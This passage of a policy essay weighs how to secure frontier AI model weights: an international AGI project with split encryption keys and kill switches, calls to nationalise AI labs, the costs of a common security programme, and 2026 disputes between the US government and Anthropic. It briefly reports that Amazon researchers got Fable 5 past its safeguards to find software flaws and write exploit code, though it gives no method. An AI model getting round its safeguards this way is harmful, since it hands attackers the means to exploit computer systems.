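MacAskill thinks that involving more countries could make security harder than in a purely American project. One part of the design might make it easier. If technically feasible, the project would encrypt the weights and divide them among the founding countries, so that decrypting them would require two-thirds of the founders to agree. Suppose that a thief had an independent 20% chance of stealing what each of nine founders held. If each held a complete copy, one successful theft would be enough, and the chance of losing the model would be about 87%. If the thief needed six of the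 nine parts, the chance would be about 0.3%.

This protects the stored weights, but a computer normally has to decrypt a model to run it, so the data centres would still need strong defences. The plan also includes kill switches that the leaders of every founding country could reach, to stop the United States from taking over the project. If one country could use its switch alone, an attacker who gained control of it could shut down the project.

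MacAskill also proposes sharing profits and access with other countries that stop training frontier models and do not attack members. These countries would have less to gain from theft and more to lose if they were caught.

MacAskill tentatively prefers this project to the feasible alternatives, including well-regulated private companies, but worries about bureaucracy and concentrated power. This conclusion favours centralising more than Davidson and Hadshar's does, though it concerns a different kind of project. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes most of this work as unfinished and says the organisation does not plan to continue it.

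Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), by MacAskill and Hadshar, considers an extreme case in which AI improves so quickly that the first project to build AGI could dominate the world. They think a private company is the least likely to reach that position, because its government could take control of it first. If a project might reach it anyway, they would prefer that several democratic governments run it under a temporary agreement, because company boards are not designed to exercise political power. They stress that this is one consideration, not an overall verdict.

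### The argument over public ownership in 2026

Public debate has moved towards government ownership, partly for reasons unrelated to security. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* traces the wider interest in nationalisation to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic early in the year over military uses of its model. By June, both President Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders were open to partial public ownership, according to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

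Others want to go further and nationalise AI companies. The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue that the state should take over OpenAI and Anthropic if investors reject them (*If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, 2026). They want the models to serve democratic values instead of profit. Ackerman comes closer to a security argument in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calling AI a weapon of mass destruction that should not belong to oligarchs.

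Opponents include Adam Thierer, who sees the proposals as the latest of many calls to put a powerful new technology under central control (*The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, R Street Institute). Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, criticises the comparison with nuclear weapons that such proposals often rely on. The companies' leaders have asked for a larger government role without proposing nationalisation. Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech’s worst nightmare* (2026) reports that Alex Karp, who runs the software company Palantir, suspects Anthropic and OpenAI of wanting the state to take on their legal and financial risks.

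None of this would necessarily produce a single project. CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that Trump told TIME magazine he "might" take stakes in the two companies. The precedent is Intel, where the government paid $8.9 billion for about 9.9% of the shares and got no board seat. A similar stake in an AI company would not by itself give officials a say over who could copy its model weights. Even if the government bought OpenAI and Anthropic outright and merged them, Google, Meta and xAI would still have their own models to protect.

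## What are the costs of a common programme?

A country can avoid concentrating power in a single project by keeping several developers, but a common security programme for all of them still has drawbacks. Its protective measures may share a flaw, slow research or intrude on staff. It may also give officials more influence over companies they dislike.

### Identical defences can fail together

In *CyberInsecurity* (2003), the security researcher Dan Geer and six colleagues argued that Microsoft's dominance had turned the world's computers into a monoculture, in which an attacker who found one flaw in Windows could use it against most desktop computers. They suggested that no operating system should run on more than half the computers in government or a critical industry.

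Security software can itself introduce a shared flaw. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights. If every AI developer had to install the same monitoring tool, one mistake in it could affect them all.

Later research partly supports Geer's argument. Miguel Garcia and colleagues (2011) compared the recorded flaws of eleven operating systems and found few that affected several systems, so variety offers some protection. But Ken Birman and Fred Schneider (2009) pointed out that many attacks exploit badly configured computers, and that experts can configure one system well for everybody to copy. They favoured artificial diversity as a defence against flaws in the software itself. Each copy of a program arranges its memory differently, so an attack that works on one copy may fail on the next.

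How much a shared weakness matters depends on what the attacker wants. Suppose each of five developers has a 5% chance of a breach in a given year. If the breaches are independent, the chance that all five are breached is about 1 in 3.2 million. If the whole risk comes from one shared tool, that chance is 1 in 20. A shared weakness is therefore much worse if the attacker wants to sabotage every developer or plant backdoors in all their models, because customers would have no safe model to switch to. But if a thief needs only one model, a single shared flaw makes a theft less likely than five separate flaws do, as the earlier example showed.

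The best reply to Geer's argument is that a standard can specify results and leave the methods to each company. A regulator might limit how fast anyone can copy weights out of a building, then send testers to try to exceed that rate. One developer could meet the limit with special network hardware and another by isolating the whole site.

This freedom produces less variety than it seems to, because most developers would still buy the same chips. People who work separately also make similar mistakes. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 students write the same program independently, and the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. A standard may have to require variety in the most critical parts, as the draft SL5 standard does by calling for encryption devices from two suppliers.

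### Slower research

No developer appears to have published a measurement of how much isolation slows its research. Anthropic is still using prototypes to find out. The closest figures concern OpenAI. Its monitoring added 20% to the computing power used, and it halted one kind of training for two weeks.

Even a modest slowdown could cancel much of the benefit of better security. If isolation made researchers 10% less productive, a developer would lose about 1.2 months of progress in a year, while better security saved an average of 1.5 months of lead in the earlier example. The comparison is rough because good security would continue to protect later models, but it is a reason to reserve full isolation for the few models that most need it.

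A review before release causes less delay because researchers can start on the next model while they wait. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US think tank, argues that a 30-day review would add little delay, since it could run alongside tests companies already do (Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*).

The government could still cause delays if it had too few evaluators. OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework addresses this by letting developers release a model if CAISI misses its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that the check would then be only as strong as the agency's capacity. According to Rasser, CAISI has roughly 30 staff and has received about $30 million in total since 2024. IFP estimates that a properly equipped centre would need about $84 million a year, far less than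 the cost of delaying a frontier model.

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) argues that some policies reduce risk without meaningfully slowing innovation. That seems right for threat warnings and outside tests, but much less so for a network with no outside connection.

### Small developers and thresholds

Many security costs are about the same for a small company as for a large one. If compliance cost $50 million a year, that would be 0.5% of revenue for a company that earned $10 billion and 10% for one that earned $500 million. Legislators therefore often exempt companies below a threshold.

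Exempting low-revenue companies leaves a gap, because a model's value to a thief does not depend on its developer's revenue. It also gives a company just below the threshold a reason to stay there. Thresholds based on computing power become outdated as better techniques reduce the amount needed to train a model of a given ability. If that amount kept halving every eight months, then after two years a developer would need only about 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations to match a model trained with 10²⁶, and California's law would not cover the new model.

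Basing duties on a model's tested abilities would close both gaps, but a small developer with a dangerous model would then have to pay the full cost. The government could pay part of it or rent out space in a shared secure data centre. Companies with no dangerous models would owe nothing.

Established companies might also gain from their closeness to officials. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, suggests that being a trusted partner of the US government could help a developer win contracts and keep competitors out. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that restricted releases may concentrate power in a few companies and agencies and divert money from repairing ordinary computer systems.

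### Vetting and privacy

Thorough vetting can involve someone's finances, health, travel and family abroad. It would affect many people in AI, because the field depends heavily on immigrants. MacroPolo, a research project at the Paulson Institute, estimated that in 2022 about 38% of top AI researchers at US institutions came from China and 37% from the United States, based on where they earned their first degrees. A programme that excluded foreign nationals could damage American research more than many thefts would, and some of the excluded researchers might go to work for America's rivals.

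Even a good vetting check would mostly flag innocent people. Suppose 5 of a company's 5,000 employees secretly work for a foreign state. A check that caught four of them and wrongly flagged 2% of everyone else would flag about 104 people, 100 of them innocent. If the company vetted only the 200 people who could copy or alter the model weights, it would wrongly flag about four. It could investigate four cases carefully and let those people do other work in the meantime.

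Security measures can also reduce customers' privacy. Anthropic keeps data from users of its Fable model for 30 days so that it can investigate attempts to get round the safeguards, and it accepts that this has a real drawback. If developers pooled account records to detect distillation, more companies would hold customers' information.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The government's use of its existing powers in June 2026 suggests what officials might do with new ones. On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations that defend computer systems.

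Three days later, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The requirement covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so it switched both models off for everyone.

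Researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws and, in one case, write code that showed how to exploit one. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, about this. Amazon has invested in Anthropic, but Rasser also calls it a competitor.

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries might obtain the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). An official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had first asked Anthropic, without success, to pause the release. Another official, quoted in Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, called the controls "a last resort" after hours of pleading with the company.

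Anthropic replied that the letter contained no details of the danger and that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that recalling models for such weaknesses would stop nearly all new releases by every frontier developer. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it.

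Anthropic later reported that every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. The company had an interest in this result, but about 80 security executives and experts also wrote to the government saying that other models had similar abilities and that the order had taken a useful tool away from defenders.

To settle the dispute, Anthropic trained a filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. On 26 June, the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June after a new evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong users, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Public access to Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic also promised the government earlier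 access to some future models, along with staff and computing power to help test them.

The legal basis was doubtful. The Commerce Department cited a 2018 law on emerging technologies and an export regulation, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power under the 2018 law before. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog questions whether using a model counts as exporting it, since the model stays on American servers. A customer, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June. In the *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), members of Congress called the order a significant new use of export controls.

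In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee that no other departments had reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to. He said officials had acted on their own assessment of the risks and not on a phone call, according to S&P Global (2026). He added that companies now know the bureau can limit the spread of their models if they do not follow Executive Order 14409. This makes the executive order's voluntary reviews harder to refuse.

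Rasser concluded that the government had no trusted way to check Amazon's claim and no moderate remedy to apply if the claim was true. He wants Congress to create an independent review agency and to write a narrow emergency power separately, with remedies that match the danger:

| What the agency finds | Remedy |
|---|---|
| A narrow way round the safeguards | A fix, followed by monitoring |
| Moderate help with misuse | Narrower access, conditions on use and better records |
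| A high-risk ability behind safeguards that users can bypass | Temporary restrictions until the developer fixes the problem |
| An acute threat to national security | An emergency order and a classified review |

In an emergency, the agency would have 72 hours to check a specific claim and 30 days to give written reasons. Restrictions would lapse if it missed its deadlines, and companies could go to court. Critics expect companies or politicians to capture such an agency. Rasser replies that a form of capture already exists, because in June one company's private report to a cabinet secretary led to the shutdown of another company's product.

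Hersman was more concerned about trust, which she thought was low because the government had seemed punitive and arbitrary. She believed the two sides needed closer contact more than stricter controls, and that her proposed fusion centre would provide that contact.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

By then, Anthropic was already in its dispute with the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 3 March 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon then ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in defence work, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

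The Pentagon relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in different courts. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down the designation under a law about adversaries who might sabotage military systems. She ruled that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Lin noted that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic, which was inconsistent with a genuine fear of sabotage.

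On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two to one. The law behind it covers any person who might sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority decided that Anthropic does this when it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and that its motives do not matter. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now designate any contractor that enforced lawful restrictions the government disliked.

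The Washington designation remains in force, but the one in California does not, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. The Washington designation covers the Pentagon's own systems and its contractors' defence work, but does not exclude Anthropic from the whole federal government (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

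On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that 17 former officials supported the company, arguing that Hegseth had announced the decision first and found reasons afterwards. On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to one, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

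### What the disputes say about security rules

In the June dispute, officials were worried about what customers could make a model do, and in the other, the Pentagon objected to limits that Anthropic had openly built in. Neither dispute concerned stolen weights or began with a test of Anthropic's defences against thieves, so they are no evidence of whether a common standard would prevent theft or whether trained inspectors would apply it fairly.

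Officials can apply loosely worded powers broadly. Hegseth used a law about tampering against a company over design choices it had declared, and a court allowed it. Legislators who want to punish the secret modification of models would need to define it more carefully. The June order could also make companies less candid. Officials reportedly acted within about a day of hearing about the weakness in Fable 5, so a developer might now hesitate to tell them about a break-in.

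Both disputes arose without a comprehensive programme, so keeping security decentralised does not protect companies from official pressure. But a programme could make such pressure easier to apply and harder to see. Officials who controlled staff clearances or owned the only SL5 data centre could punish a developer through delays, without issuing an order that a court could review. MeriTalk reports that the June memorandum offering developers security help already allows agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its aims.

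Unpredictable decisions could also weaken security abroad. After the June shutdown, European politicians called for AI that the US government could not switch off, and RUSI reports that a group of British companies plans to design a sovereign frontier model. Each new developer outside the American programme would be another target for theft.

### Spreading control and limiting secrecy

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, expects the state to take control of frontier AI whether or not anyone designs a good programme. In *Locked Down*, he argues that officials will see dangers that companies can only make less likely or postpone, which will not satisfy an intelligence agency. The state can also enforce its wishes, because developers depend on huge data centres and the government's goodwill. After each scare, officials overreach and then retreat, but keep some of the new control.

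The June dispute fits this pattern, since Anthropic's promises to the government outlasted the controls, which ended after 18 days. But the dispute also suggests that companies, experts and courts can push back, so further control may be less certain than Leicht thinks.

Leicht would accept more state control but divide it among several bodies. Civilian agencies would share the work with intelligence agencies, and Congress would soon pass at least a basic law. Outside evaluators would become skilled enough that the NSA could not claim to be the only competent judge. He also likes the idea of an investigator modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents and can demand evidence but cannot regulate.

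Dividing control is also risky. At Y-12, split responsibility was one reason broken cameras went unrepaired. It would probably be safer for several bodies to judge a developer's security but for only one to have the duty to order repairs.

Secrecy makes such failures harder for people outside the government to notice. RUSI objects that the US uses a classified threshold to decide which models to review, whereas the EU's powers to examine models come from a published law. Leicht adds that secrecy tends to grow, because once information is classified, only people with clearances can claim to understand the problem. After the Hugging Face incident, METR and Redwood Research could examine what had gone wrong at OpenAI. If an intelligence agency had investigated alone, the public might have learned much less.

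Some secrecy is still necessary. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues generally favour public disclosure about the automation of AI research, with the most sensitive details going only to the government. For mock attacks, publishing only the totals, as the NRC does, would be a similar compromise.

### Designing for lower costs

The table lists a way to reduce each cost and what would remain of it.

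| Cost | Design choice | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Shared weakness | Specify results, and require two suppliers for the most critical parts | Developers still share chips |
| Slower research | Isolate only the most dangerous models, and run reviews alongside the company's own tests | Work on those models is slower |
| Barriers to entry | Set duties by tested ability, and subsidise small developers | Taxpayers pay, and some companies come to depend on the state |
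| Intrusive vetting | Vet only people who can copy or alter weights, and let them appeal | Other staff can still leak insights |
| Arbitrary decisions | Require written reasons, deadlines and graded remedies, with review by a court | Officials can still apply informal pressure |
| Hidden failures | Publish test results in total, and show the details to Congress and outside reviewers | The public cannot check the details |

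Deadlines protect companies from endless reviews, but they let dangerous models through if the agency has too few staff to finish on time. Rasser cites proposals for $100 million a year in funding and would pay for the agency with public money instead of industry fees. Public funding would make the agency less dependent on the companies it reviews and spare small developers another fixed cost.

The programme could also separate the people who test a developer's defences from the officials who decide on releases and military contracts. A company could then report a break-in without risking the withdrawal of its model, though it should still face a penalty for hiding a break-in.

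Rasser would make the agency's powers expire unless Congress renewed them. This would force legislators to check whether the agency was working. But the chemical security programme had such an expiry date, and it ended after one senator objected. A compulsory review that left the rules in force would avoid that risk, though it would make a bad programme harder to end.
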